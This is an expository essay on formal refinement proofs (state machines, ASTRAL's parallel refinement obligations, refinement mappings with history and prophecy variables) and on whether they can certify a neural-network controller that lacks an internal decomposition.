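# Can refinement proofs certify a learned controller that has no decomposition?

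## What refinement claims and what a learned controller leaves out

Refinement is a relation between an abstract and a detailed description of a system, and also the name of a verification method based on that relation. An engineer writes down what the system may do (the upper level) and how it works (the lower level), then proves that the lower level never does anything the upper level rules out. The method has a solid record with conventional software. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, list operating-system kernels, file systems and cloud hypervisors among the large code bases verified with it. Spichkova (2014), in *Refinement-Based Specification*, treats any proof about a system as a refinement proof, since one can always rewrite the property as a very abstract specification. That reading suits controllers, where the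 property to prove is often as short as "the cars do not collide".

### State machines and their behaviours

A state gives a value to every variable of the system. A behaviour is one complete run, written as a sequence of states, and a step is a pair of consecutive states in that sequence. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) specifies a system as a state machine, which consists of one formula describing the possible starting states and another describing how the state can change in a step. The second formula may allow several next states, so one state machine usually has many behaviours.

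In *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, Lamport (1996) explains refinement with a digital clock whose minute display is covered with tape, so that only the hour, hr, is visible. The hour starts at any value from 1 to 12, and each step changes it so that hr⁺ = (hr mod 12) + 1, where hr⁺ is the value after the step. When the tape is removed, the new specification has a second variable, min, which advances at every step, while hr changes only when min goes from 59 to 0. Removing the tape doesn't change how the hour display behaves, but the new clock violates the old specification because its hour stays the same for 59 steps in a row, and the old specification requires a new hour at every step.

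Lamport fixes this by letting every specification include stuttering steps, which leave that specification's own variables unchanged. Every behaviour of the hour-and-minute clock is then also a behaviour of the hour clock, and that inclusion is refinement. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) says that a lower-level specification implements an upper-level one if the upper level allows every externally visible behaviour that the lower level allows.

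A refinement claim is incomplete until someone has fixed which variables count as "externally visible" and how to read them across the two levels. In a later episode of Lamport's story, a replacement clock changes its two displays at slightly different moments, so it shows 7:00 on the way from 7:59 to 8:00. This clock does not refine the hour-and-minute clock for someone who sees both displays, but if the minutes are covered, it refines the hour clock. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register that starts with the integer −3 at the upper level and with the bits 1111100 at the lower. Without a rule for reading bits as integers, the question of whether one implements the other has no answer. For a controller, the corresponding rule links its inputs and outputs to the variables of the specification, and is called the interface mapping below.

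The usual way to prove an inclusion is to find a refinement mapping, a function from lower-level states to upper-level states under which each lower-level step becomes either an allowed upper-level step or no step at all. For the clocks, the function drops the minutes. The step from 7:58 to 7:59 becomes no step, and the step from 7:59 to 8:00 becomes the allowed step from 7 to 8. With this mapping, the proof only has to cover single states and pairs of states, not infinite sequences, which can't practically be compared one by one.

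### Why safety passes from the upper level to the lower

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make this exact. Treat a property P as a set of behaviours, write σ for a behaviour, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any infinite continuation. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that, for all β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

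So if a behaviour breaks P, it has some finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Avoiding collisions fits this definition, because nothing a car does after a crash can undo it. Reaching the destination is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning can break it, because a car that has not arrived yet may still do so.

A property P is a set of behaviours, and a system satisfies P when all its behaviours are in P. Let L and U be the sets of visible behaviours of the lower and upper levels. Refinement gives L ⊆ U and the proof about the upper level gives U ⊆ P, so L ⊆ P, and the lower level satisfies P too. P must concern only visible variables, since the behaviours in L and U describe nothing else.

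The line does not use the fact that P is a safety property, and it would work for any set of behaviours. Safety properties differ in how they are proved. Alpern and Schneider observe that a safety proof rests on an invariance argument, whereas a liveness proof requires an argument from well-foundedness (roughly, some quantity that cannot go on decreasing forever). An invariance argument requires finding an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and cannot be left by any allowed step. Such a set is much more convenient to look for when the lower level is a mass of numbers with no clear structure.

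Safety is also a weak guarantee. A stopped clock satisfies the safety part of the hour-clock specification because that part allows stuttering forever, so Lamport has to add a separate formula to require that the display keep changing. Similarly, a parked car satisfies many driving requirements that only forbid things.

### Two views of refinement

*Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Kolano, Furia and colleagues, 2010) describes two uses of the word "refinement" for replacing an abstract module A with a detailed module B. In the first, B must preserve all of A's observable properties. In the second, B's observable behaviours must be a subset of A's, so refining a system removes some of its nondeterminism.

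The two demands are equivalent for properties of single behaviours. If B's behaviours are a subset of A's, then any property that holds for every behaviour of A also holds for every behaviour of B. Conversely, if B keeps every such property of A, it keeps the property of being a behaviour of A, so B's behaviours are a subset of A's. The demands differ for properties of the whole set of behaviours, such as "the output can be 1". B can lose this property by never producing a 1, without having any behaviour that A lacks. To keep every property of this kind, B would need exactly the visible behaviours of A, a requirement called observational equivalence, which Kolano and colleagues regard as too restrictive for general use.

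Safety needs only the subset view. A sensible driving specification permits many accelerations in most situations, but a deterministic network outputs only one. Read strictly, the first view would reject nearly every network for this reason alone, even if every acceleration it outputs is permitted.

Under the subset view, refinement can break properties that compare several runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a very small example. A system can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, with the choice left open. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 can appear whatever h is. A refinement that always outputs h violates the policy by revealing the secret, even though the original system allowed every one of its runs.

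Realistic code can also refine its specification and still leak information. Sun and colleagues describe a message-passing service for a multicore operating system in which the abstract "send" operation silently drops a message when the receiver's queue is full. A careless implementation returns an error code instead. If the proof compares only the contents of the queues, this implementation refines the abstract one. But a receiver that has no permission to contact a sender can now signal to it by emptying its own queue or letting it fill. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a concurrent stack that refines a simple atomic stack but still allows a program that uses it to leak a confidential value.

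Clarkson and Schneider use the word hyperproperty for a requirement on a set of behaviours as a whole. Refinement preserves hyperproperties that only forbid combinations of runs, such as two runs that start out alike to an outsider and later look different, because removing runs cannot create a forbidden combination. It can break hyperproperties that require certain runs to exist, such as the secrecy policy, which needed the runs with the other output to conceal the secret. It can also break requirements on averages. If the mean response time over all executions must be below one second, a refinement that keeps only the slow executions will violate the requirement. A refinement proof for a controller can therefore carry over "never collides", but it gives no assurance about average performance across trips or about what an observer could learn from watching the vehicle.

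### A trained function in the loop

A controller works in a closed loop with a plant, the physical system it controls, as described by a model. Sensors turn the plant's state into an observation, the controller turns the observation into an action, and the plant evolves under that action until the controller runs again. The time between two runs is the control period. The controller can't choose a new action during this period, so each action must be safe until the next run, even if that run comes as late as the model permits.

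In a learned controller, or policy, the middle of this loop is a trained function, usually a neural network. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey such policies in robotics and report that implementing them as deep networks has made them hard to interpret and awkward to analyze with traditional formal methods.

Kolano and colleagues illustrate traditional analysis with a circuit that computes a·b + c·d. Its upper-level description has a named variable, output, and a named transition, compute. The transition has an entry assertion (the condition under which it may start, here always true), an exit assertion (afterwards, output equals a·b + c·d) and a stated duration. The refined circuit has two multipliers working in parallel and an adder that combines their results. Because the designers chose these parts for a purpose,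 they can state which part carries out which piece of the upper-level description. This statement is a decomposition, and the proof obligations for the refined circuit start from it.

A trained network has no such decomposition. Training adjusts the weights in its layers until the network earns enough reward or imitates its examples closely enough. None of its units has an entry or exit assertion, and designers can't say that the third layer, for example, estimates the distance to the car ahead, because they never assigned it that task.

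A network is still a precisely defined function. Anyone who has the weights can compute its output for any input and can write the entire function as a formula, though a long one. But the network lacks the intermediate claims from which one would normally build a proof.

### A small example

A constructed example will make this concrete. The vehicle comes from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, who call it "cartoonishly simplified"; the network and the numbers are additions for illustration. A vehicle moves along a line. Its position is p, it starts with p above 0, and the safety requirement is that p stays above 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and runs at least once every T = 0.5 seconds. Between runs the plant obeys p′ = v, where p′ is the rate of change of p. The controller is the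 network

v = −1.5 ReLU(p), with ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This network has a single ReLU and only one weight of interest. At p = 2 it outputs v = −3, which drives the vehicle towards the forbidden region. The vehicle slows as it gets closer.

The upper level here can be very permissive, requiring only that p starts above 0 and stays above 0. The lower level is the network together with the plant. The interface mapping is trivial because the network reads p and outputs v directly, but it would not be trivial if the input were a camera image.

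Motion in continuous time requires one adjustment to the definitions. Prebet and colleagues work in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete choices with motion along differential equations. They define refinement by reachable states, so one program refines another from a given state if the second can reach every state that the first can. For a requirement on single states, such as p > 0, comparing reachable states works as well as comparing behaviours. The motion in their programs may stop at any moment up to T, so every position along the way counts as reachable, including any that violates the requirement between two runs of the controller.

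Suppose the vehicle starts at p = 2 and the controller always runs at the last permitted moment. Its positions at those moments begin 2, 0.5, 0.125. Nothing has gone wrong so far, but this is one of infinitely many possible runs, since the vehicle may start anywhere above 0 and the controller may run early, at irregular intervals. A refinement proof has to cover all of them at once. Searching through runs for a violation, which Manganaris and colleagues class as falsification, is good at finding bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

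A reader can understand a one-unit network as a whole and hardly needs a decomposition, but that is not possible with a million weights. However, refinement as defined above concerns only visible behaviour, and decomposition belongs to one way of proving it, so the lack of a decomposition does not by itself show that a proof is impossible. Given a specification, a plant model and a network, can refinement be proved when nobody has said which part of the network does what?

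## How a refinement into parallel components is checked

The refinement mapping for the clocks only had to drop the minutes. A mapping is harder to state and check when several lower-level components work at the same time and the specification also fixes how long things take. Kolano and colleagues developed a method for this case in ASTRAL, a formal specification language for real-time systems. Their example, a circuit that computes a·b + c·d, is small enough for a complete proof. That proof relies on facts about every part of the circuit, so it shows clearly what is missing when nobody can describe the parts.

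### Transitions that take time

An ASTRAL specification describes a system as a set of state machines that run in parallel, called processes or components. A component changes its variables only by executing transitions, and the new values appear only when a transition ends. Each transition has an entry assertion, an exit assertion and a duration greater than zero. A component executes one transition at a time, and it starts one as soon as it is idle and some entry assertion holds. If several transitions could start, the specification does not determine which one does.

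Some transitions are exported, which means the outside world can call them. An exported transition starts only if it has an unserved call. Components communicate by reading each other's exported variables and the start and end times of each other's exported transitions.

In ASTRAL, the counterpart of a behaviour is an execution history, which records the value of every variable at every time and when each transition was called, started and ended. Formulas can refer to this record. For example, past(output, t) is the value of output at time t. An ASTRAL invariant is a formula that must hold at every moment of every history, whatever the environment does. Unlike an inductive invariant, it need not be strong enough for its truth before a step to guarantee its truth after the step.

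At the upper level, the circuit is a single component with one transition, compute(a, b, c, d), which is exported and has a constant duration, dur1. The invariant is that, from dur1 after the latest start of compute until the present, output equals a·b + c·d for the inputs of that start. Designers prove this once, at the upper level. They then prove separately that the next level down implements the upper one, so the invariant holds there too.

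### The IMPL mapping

The link between two levels is a mapping called IMPL, which assigns a lower-level counterpart to every type, constant, variable and transition of the upper level. It extends to whole formulas in the natural way, for example IMPL(a·b) = IMPL(a)·IMPL(b), so it can translate any upper-level assertion into a lower-level one. A single variable may draw on several components. In one of the examples, x at the upper level is the average of a variable y in component P1 and a variable z in component P2:

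IMPL(x) = (P1.y + P2.z) / 2.

The designer writes IMPL from the upper level to the lower, but for variables it serves as a refinement mapping, which goes from the lower level to the upper. Given P1.y and P2.z, one can compute the x they represent.

The two levels can use different types. If the upper level stores a set and the lower level stores a list, the assertion "t is in the set" has no meaning at the lower level until the designer defines "is in" for lists. One set also corresponds to many lists, because lists have an order. ASTRAL therefore has an operator, choose, that stands for any value meeting a given condition, so the implementer can still pick the order. The same operator handles a gate that is either open or closed at the upper level but open, opening, closing or closed at the lower level, where the first three all count as open.

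### Why mapping whole transitions is not enough

An earlier version of ASTRAL's refinement mechanism, from 1995, maps each upper-level transition as a unit. A selection mapping sends an upper-level transition to exactly one of several lower-level transitions, each with a condition called a guard. A sequence mapping sends it to a fixed chain of lower-level transitions that run in order without interruption. Both assume that the lower level is a single component, so they cannot describe two multipliers working in parallel. At best, they can describe one multiplication followed by the other, in either order.

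Kolano (1999), in *Tools and Techniques for the Design and Systematic Analysis of Real-Time Systems*, also showed that the 1995 proof obligations were unsound, meaning that they could all hold for a lower level that violates the specification. A list of obligations therefore needs its own correctness argument. In one counterexample, the upper level starts with x = 5 and has the invariant x ≥ 0, while the lower level starts with x = −2. No obligation compared the starting states. Another counterexample has a selection with two options, where the guard on the second is always false. The obligations for that option hold trivially because they assume the guard. But the option's entry assertion is always true, so the lower level can execute it at any time, with the wrong effect.

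An obvious extension, adding an operator for "in parallel", works for the circuit but fails for another simple design. With this operator, the circuit's compute transition would map to the two multiplications in parallel, followed by the addition.

For example, a production cell might make one item per time unit after warming up for one time unit. At the upper level, the transition initialize runs from time 0 to 1, and produce then runs from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on. The designer implements this with two slower cells that each need two time units per item and start one time unit apart. Cell 1 works from 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on, and cell 2 works from 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and so on. Together they still produce one item per time unit.

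The upper-level produce transition that runs from time 1 to time 2 starts when cell 2 starts a job and ends when cell 1 finishes the job it started at time 0. Its start and end belong to different lower-level transitions on different machines, so no sequence or selection of lower-level transitions, parallel or not, corresponds to it.

### Separate mappings for start, end and call

The solution is to stop mapping the transition as a whole. For each upper-level transition, the designer gives one lower-level formula for "it starts now" and another for "it ends now". If the transition is exported, a third formula covers "it receives a call now". For the staggered cells, the formulas for produce are:

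- Start: if the time is even, cell 1 starts its produce now; if odd, cell 2 starts its produce now.
- End: if the time is even, cell 1 ends its produce now; if odd, cell 2 ends its produce now.

These formulas contain a small mistake. Cell 1 starts its first job at time 0, so the start formulas for produce and initialize are both true then. The upper-level component can't start two transitions at once, and no produce ends at time 1 to match the start at time 0. Adding the condition that the time is greater than 0 fixes the mistake. *Parallel Refinement Mechanisms for Real-Time Systems* (Kolano, Kemmerer and Mandrioli, 2000) gives the same formulas and reports that ASTRAL's tools did not yet support parallel refinement. The uncorrected mapping would fail the obligations below, so probably nobody had checked this example by machine.

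With start and end formulas, the new mechanism can express every sequence and selection mapping. Calls are more restricted because refinement may not change the interface to the outside world, so every exported transition of the lower level must appear in some call formula. Between start and end, the designer has much more freedom than in traditional parallel composition, which usually makes modules start and stop together. Lower-level actions can overlap, and their durations can be unrelated to those of upper-level actions, as long as their effects appear at times that the upper level allows.

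### The four statements and the ten obligations

A lower level implements an upper level if its history, read through IMPL, matches a history of the upper level. Kolano and colleagues break this into four statements:

- V (values): a mapped variable only takes values that the upper level allows at that time.
- C (changes): a mapped variable changes only when an upper-level transition ends.
- S (starts): an upper-level transition starts if and only if its mapped start occurs.
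- E (ends): an upper-level transition ends if and only if its mapped end occurs.

If all four hold, upper-level formulas and their translations are about the same history, so whatever is true above is true below.

Kolano first tried to prove the four statements directly, but found the overhead too high even for simple systems. The proofs had to reason about both levels at once, which required a new set of axioms. Choices that the specifications left open were also a problem. For example, if two transitions could start at the same moment and the upper level executes the first, nothing forces the lower level to make the matching choice, so the proof would need an "oracle" to tie the choices together.

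The indirect route avoids this. Eight axioms define how any ASTRAL component runs. Under one of them, for example, a transition starts only if its entry assertion holds. One can translate each axiom through IMPL and prove the translation using only facts about the lower level. Seven of the axioms become proof obligations, and the eighth becomes an assumption, for reasons explained later with the circuit. Two more obligations concern durations. In an ordinary component, a transition automatically ends after its stated duration, but here the designer defines start and end separately, so the time between them might not match that duration. The tenth obligation covers any axioms the designer stated about their own types and constants.

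In the table, "mapped" means translated through IMPL.

| Group | What must be proved about the lower level |
|---|---|
| Durations | No mapped end occurs before the mapped duration has passed since time 0. |
| Durations | A mapped start occurs at time t if and only if the mapped end occurs at t plus the mapped duration. |
| Entry | At every mapped start, the mapped entry assertion holds. |
| Exit | At every mapped end, the mapped exit assertion holds. |
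| Calls | A mapped start of an exported transition occurs only if a mapped call is waiting. |
| Exclusion | After a mapped start, no other mapped start occurs until the mapped duration has passed. |
| Firing | If some mapped transition could start and none is in progress, some mapped start occurs. |
| Unchanged variables | Mapped variables keep their values as long as no mapped end occurs. |
| Initial state | The mapped starting condition holds at time 0. |
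| Local axioms | The designers' own axioms, once mapped, hold at all times. |

The initial-state and exit obligations imply statement V, because variables start with allowed values and receive allowed values at each end. The obligation on unchanged variables implies C. The firing obligation implies one direction of S, and the entry, call and exclusion obligations together imply the other. E follows from S and the two obligations on durations.

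The firing obligation makes this method stricter than a proof of safety alone, because it rules out a component that does nothing while a call is waiting. But it only requires that *some* transition start, so the lower level may still drop some of the transitions the upper level allows. Kolano uses this to let a transition take any of several durations. The upper level contains several copies of the transition that differ only in duration, and a faster implementation maps the start and end of the slower copies to FALSE. Firing still holds because whenever a discarded copy could start, a remaining one could too.

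Once the ten obligations are proved, an upper-level proof can be converted almost mechanically into a lower-level one. A proof of an invariant I reduces I to TRUE in a chain of steps, each combining ordinary logic with one of the axioms about how components run. To prove IMPL(I), one replaces each axiom with its translation and keeps the logical steps, adjusting them where the mapping changed a type. For the circuit, an upper-level proof can use the exit axiom to show that output is right when compute ends, and the axiom on unchanged variables to show that it stays right. The translated axioms give the same conclusions about the lower-level variable that represents output.

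### The circuit, obligation by obligation

The lower level of the circuit consists of two multipliers, M1 and M2, and an adder, A1. Each multiplier has one exported transition, multiply, which takes 2 time units and sets the variable product to the product of the multiplier's two inputs. After a multiplication ends, the multiplier must wait at least 1 time unit before starting another. The adder has one transition, add, which takes 1 time unit. Its entry assertion is that both multipliers finish a multiplication exactly when add starts, and its exit assertion is sum = M1.product + M2.product.

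| Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|
| output | A1.sum |
| dur1 | 3 |
| compute starts | multiply starts on M1 and on M2 |
| compute ends | add ends on A1 |
| call of compute(a, b, c, d) | call of multiply(a, b) on M1 and of multiply(c, d) on M2 |

If a call with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 arrives at time 0, the multipliers work until time 2 and produce 2 and 12. The adder then works until time 3 and produces 14.

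**Durations.** An addition can start only when multiplications end, which is at time 2 or later, so no addition ends before time 3. The remaining claim is that both multiplications start at t − 3 if and only if an addition ends at t. Suppose that both start at t − 3. They end together at t − 1, which satisfies the adder's entry assertion. The adder must also be idle then. If it were busy, it would have started between t − 2 and t − 1, when some multiplication ended, but both multiplications were still running throughout that interval. So the addition starts at t − 1 and ends at t. Conversely, an addition that ends at t started at t − 1, so both multiplications ended at t − 1 and started at t − 3.

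**Entry and exit.** The entry assertion of compute is TRUE, so it needs no proof. For the exit, suppose an addition ends at time t. By the adder's exit assertion, sum at time t equals M1.product + M2.product at time t − 1. Both multiplications ended at t − 1, having started at t − 3 with some inputs (a, b) and (c, d). By the multipliers' exit assertions, the products are a·b and c·d, so sum equals a·b + c·d.

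M1 and M2 each start multiply only if they have received a call that they had not yet served. The proof also needs both calls to have arrived at the same time. This follows from the assumption that a lower-level call happens only as part of a call that the mapping describes, so M1 never receives a call without M2 receiving one at the same time. Kolano points out that this assumption places no new demand on the environment, because it only restates that lower-level calls come from upper-level calls as the mapping specifies.

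**Exclusion.** After a multiplication starts at t, the multiplier is busy until t + 2 and must then wait 1 more time unit, so the next multiplication cannot start before t + 3. Compute may also start again at t + 3, because its mapped duration is 3.

**Firing.** This obligation takes the most work. Suppose a call of compute is waiting at time t and no compute has started since t − 3. The proof must show that both multipliers start at t. The hypothesis rules out only that they started together in that period, so one might have started alone and still be busy. The proof therefore first shows, by induction over time, that they always start together. At time 0, both are idle and free to start, and calls reach both or neither, so both start or neither does. Suppose they have always started together before some later time, and M1 starts at that time. M1 must be idle, with its pause over and a call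 waiting. M2 has the same history of starts and calls, so it is in the same state and starts too. With this lemma, the hypothesis means that neither multiplier has started since t − 3. Both are idle at t with their pauses over, so both start.

One remaining obligation is to show that A1.sum changes only when an addition ends. This holds because the variables of an ASTRAL component change only when one of its transitions ends. The last two obligations are trivial because the circuit has no starting condition and no local axioms.

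The obligations require a pause of exactly 1 time unit between multiplications. If the pause were shorter, the multipliers could start on a new call while the adder was still busy with the previous one, and exclusion would fail. Firing would fail with a longer pause, because a call could be waiting at time t + 3 while the multipliers were idle. The designer of the lower level therefore has to know the adder's duration when writing the multipliers' entry assertion.

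### What the proof of the circuit assumes

Suppose two calls of compute arrive at the same instant, one with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other with inputs 5, 6, 7, 8. The correct outputs are 14 and 86. M1 has two pairs waiting, (1, 2) and (5, 6), and M2 has (3, 4) and (7, 8). If M1 takes (1, 2) first and M2 takes (7, 8) first, the circuit computes 1·2 + 7·8 = 58, which is wrong for both calls. The remaining pairs would then give 5·6 + 3·4 = 42.

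The exit obligation worked out above would not catch this mix-up. It requires sum to match the inputs with which the two multipliers actually started, and 58 does match 1, 2, 7 and 8. The eighth axiom, that a transition always takes its inputs from a single waiting call, excludes the mix-up. The axiom's translation would require the two multipliers to take their pairs from the same upper-level call.

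Kolano and colleagues assume this translation rather than prove it, because ASTRAL cannot specify the behaviour that a proof would start from. When several calls are waiting, each component chooses among them freely and independently, and no ASTRAL specification of M1 and M2 can make their choices always agree. The refinement theorem therefore applies only to circuits whose builders have ensured agreement by some other means, for example by never letting two requests wait at once. This unproved condition is substantial because a real circuit that violates it gives wrong answers even though each of its parts works perfectly.

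### A telephone exchange

The larger test of the method is the central control of a telephone system. It performs ten services for the phones in its area, such as giving a dial tone, processing a dialled digit and connecting a call. The system's main requirement is that a phone get a dial tone within two seconds. The top level describes the control as one component. The first refinement splits it into ten servers that work in parallel, one for each service. The next refinement is worked out for the server that connects calls, and splits it into an array of "microservers" that each handle one call at a time.

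To allow for parallel servers, the designers gave the top level one short transition that begins service for a set of phones and another that completes it for a possibly different set. If a single transition served a batch of phones from start to finish, every server would have to wait for the slowest. The designers also limited the number of phones in service at once to a constant, K_max. Mapping K_max to 1 gives an exchange that serves one phone at a time, and mapping it to the combined capacity of the servers gives the parallel exchange.

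The state of a phone (idle, ready to dial, ringing and so on) caused the main difficulty. It is a single variable at the top level, and six of the ten services change it. ASTRAL allows only one component to write any given variable, so the servers cannot share it. The refinement therefore replaces the variable with a set of timestamps, one for each possible state, and gives each timestamp to the server responsible for that state. A server changes the phone's state by writing the current time into its own timestamp, and the mapping defines the phone's state as the one with the latest timestamp. If idle has the timestamp 10, ready to dial has 27 and ringing has 34, the phone is ringing.

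This works only if two servers never stamp the same phone at the same time. That could happen if a caller hung up while a slow server was still handling the call and another server tried to set the phone to idle. The design prevents this by letting a server take on a phone only if no other server is serving it. A phone also needs only one service next at any given time, so two servers never start on the same phone together.

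The obligations are much harder to prove for the exchange than for the circuit, where the entry obligation was simply TRUE. Each of the ten servers picks its own set of phones, and one has to prove that the top level permits the union of these sets. No server may exceed its capacity, no phone may be in service already, and no phone may be left waiting for a server that still has room. Kolano and colleagues concede that there is "no 'silver bullet'" in the method, and that a complex system still needs a complex formalization and complex proofs. They argue that the extra effort is proportional to the flexibility a design uses, and the contrast between the circuit and the exchange supports this. However, two worked examples are not much evidence about effort in general, and Kolano and colleagues don't report how long the proofs took.

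### Would a flat proof be just as easy?

A "flat" proof shows directly, without layers, that the lowest level meets the original requirements. Kolano and colleagues grant that in some cases it may be no harder than the layered proof, but they argue that layers help when the system changes. If a company first builds its system for a single processor and later moves to several, it has to redo only a fraction of the design and its proofs, and the layers make clear which fraction. For example, the exchange's sequential and parallel versions share one top level, so anything proved at that level holds for both.

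However, the answer concerns the second proof and does little for someone who needs only one. It also depends on changes being local, and retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once. The upper-level proof would still hold because it doesn't involve the network, but a proof about how the old weights implement the upper level might contain nothing reusable.

### What the lower level has to supply

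Nobody can even write down the ten obligations for a lower level without the following:

- **Named components.** The mapping refers to M1, M2 and A1 and to their variables.
- **Entry and exit assertions for each component.** The exit proof for the circuit consists of little else than the adder's exit assertion and the multipliers' exit assertions, put together.
- **A duration for each transition.** The proofs about durations, exclusion and firing all count backwards or forwards from a known start or end.
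- **A stated mapping**, including formulas for when each upper-level transition starts, ends and receives a call.

The one-unit network from the vehicle example, v = −1.5 ReLU(p), could be a single component with a single transition in this scheme. The entry assertion would be TRUE, the exit assertion would be the network's entire formula, and the duration would be the network's computation time. That would leave only the interface mapping to state. But one would have to prove the exit obligation for the whole formula at once, because it would no longer split into two products and a sum that can be checked separately.

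## When a mapping exists and what its absence can mean

The ten obligations for the circuit all start from a mapping that its designers wrote. Nobody writes one for a trained network, but one may still exist. Abadi and Lamport showed for state machines in general that if refinement holds, a mapping exists, provided that one may add certain variables to the lower level and that the two specifications meet three conditions. For safety requirements, the conditions are easy to meet, and the mapping does not have to refer to the network's internals.

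### The definition

For Abadi and Lamport, a specification consists of a state machine and a supplementary property, which is a further requirement on whole behaviours and usually expresses liveness. Each state has a visible part and an internal part. A refinement mapping from a lower level S₁ to an upper level S₂ is a function f from the states of S₁ to the states of S₂ that meets four requirements:

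1. f leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
2. f takes starting states to starting states.
3. If S₁ allows a step from s to t, then either S₂ allows a step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
4. f takes every behaviour of S₁ to a behaviour that satisfies S₂'s supplementary property.

Only the fourth requirement concerns whole behaviours. It does not apply if the upper level is a state machine with no supplementary property, and a pure safety specification can be written as such a machine.

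The function f can fail to exist even when refinement holds, because it depends only on the current lower-level state. The upper level may keep information that the lower level has discarded, make a choice earlier than the lower level does, or take more steps.

### A maximum without its inputs

*Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) illustrates forgetting with a system that receives integers and displays the largest one so far. The upper level stores the set of all inputs and displays its maximum. The lower level stores only the last input and the maximum, which it updates whenever a larger input arrives. Before the first input, the set is empty and both levels display −∞. Only the display is visible, and both levels can produce exactly the same displays, so each refines the other.

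Mapping the set to its maximum is easy. In the other direction, no mapping exists. Compare two runs:

| Inputs | Lower-level state afterwards | Set that the upper level must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | last input 5, maximum 5 | {5} |
| 3, then 5 | last input 5, maximum 5 | {3, 5} |

The upper level has to start from the empty set, and its display can change to a new number only if that number joins the set, so the entries in the last column are the only possible ones. Both runs end in the same lower-level state but require different sets, so no function f can map that state to the right set for both runs.

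Adding a history variable h to the lower level fixes this. It starts as the empty set, and each input x changes it to h ∪ {x}. The two runs now end in different states, one with h = {5} and the other with h = {3, 5}, and the mapping returns h as the upper level's set. The updates match because the upper level also adds each input to its set. The displays agree because the maximum always equals the largest element of h, an invariant proved by induction over the inputs.

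Adding h is legitimate because nothing else depends on it. Abadi and Lamport require that every step of the extended machine either be a step of the original or leave the original's state unchanged, and that the extended machine be able to take any step the original could, whatever the value of h. So h neither adds nor blocks behaviours, and anything proved about the visible behaviour of the extended system also holds for the original. The product does not need to include h, which exists only in the proof.

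### Choices made too early

History variables were already common in the 1980s. Then Jim Saxe found a simple example that they could not handle, and Lamport responded with prophecy variables, which predict the future. Abadi and Lamport began their joint work from Lamport's hunch that history and prophecy variables together were all one needed. The hunch was right, but only under some hypotheses that Lamport hadn't suspected.

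*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives a small example. A visible variable x alternates between blank and an integer, which represents sending and receiving a message. At the lower level, the sender picks an integer when it sends. The upper level has a hidden variable z that already holds the next integer while x is blank. Both levels produce the same sequences of messages. But when x is blank, the past does not determine the value of z, so no history variable can supply it.

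The repair is a prophecy variable p, which starts as an arbitrary integer. The extended lower level may send an integer only if it equals p, and after sending, p takes a new arbitrary value. No message sequence is lost, because for any sequence there is a run in which p always equals the next integer sent. The mapping sets z to p when x is blank, and to blank when x holds an integer.

This is the newer kind of prophecy variable. The 1988 kind was a history variable with time running backwards, and one had to be able to take every possible backward step from every state of the extended machine. Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. Their replacement predicts which of several actions will happen next, so one can reason forwards from the present. If a prediction turns out to be impossible, the extended machine stops, which is harmless because the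 safety part of a specification always permits stopping. If a liveness requirement forbids stopping, it removes the runs with impossible predictions and leaves the others.

Sometimes it is better to change the specification. Lamport and Merz discuss an algorithm that reads several memory registers while other processes write to them. The specification requires the whole read to happen at one instant, but that instant can depend on later writes, so a direct proof needs a prophecy variable. They insert an intermediate specification that lists every memory content since the read began and picks one when the read ends. Proving that the algorithm refines this version takes only a history variable, and prophecy is needed only to prove that the intermediate version refines the original. They add that when a mapping needs auxiliary variables, the upper level's state contains information that an implementation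 does not need.

The remaining reason a mapping may not exist is that the implementation takes fewer steps than its specification. Suppose both are clocks that show hours and minutes and hide the seconds. The specification advances by one second per step and the implementation by ten. Between changes of the minute, the specification needs 59 hidden steps, but the implementation has only five to map to them. The solution is to add a variable to the implementation that counts down through extra steps in which nothing else changes. A network that outputs an action in one step would need the same kind of variable if its specification described the decision as several steps.

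### The theorem and its three conditions

The completeness theorem applies when S₁ implements S₂, S₁ is machine closed, and S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism and is internally continuous. It guarantees that a refinement mapping to S₂ exists once a suitable history variable and then a suitable prophecy variable are added to S₁. In the proof, the history variable records the whole run so far. The prophecy variable holds a prefix of an S₂ run that looks the same from outside, and the mapping returns the last state of that prefix.

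*Machine closure* means that every finite beginning the state machine allows can be extended to a complete behaviour, one that satisfies both the state machine and the supplementary property. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2005) gives a small program that is not machine closed. Its counter jumps from 0 to any positive integer, and from any other value it decreases by 2. The supplementary property requires the counter to be 0 infinitely often. The state machine allows a jump to 5, but the supplementary property rules it out, because the counter then goes to 3, 1, −1 and so on without ever reaching 0. This is a problem because requirement 3 covers every step of the state machine, including steps that no complete behaviour contains.

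*Finite invisible nondeterminism* means that the visible part of any finite beginning of a run leaves only finitely many possibilities for what the upper level did internally. The sender violates this, since z can be any integer before the first message. Abadi and Lamport use a counter to explain why they needed the condition. The counter goes up by 1 at each step and may stop at any time or never. Adding a variable that predicts how many steps remain, with any natural number as a possible value, forces the counter to stop eventually, because the prediction drops by 1 at each step until it reaches 0. This changes the system, which an auxiliary variable must never do.

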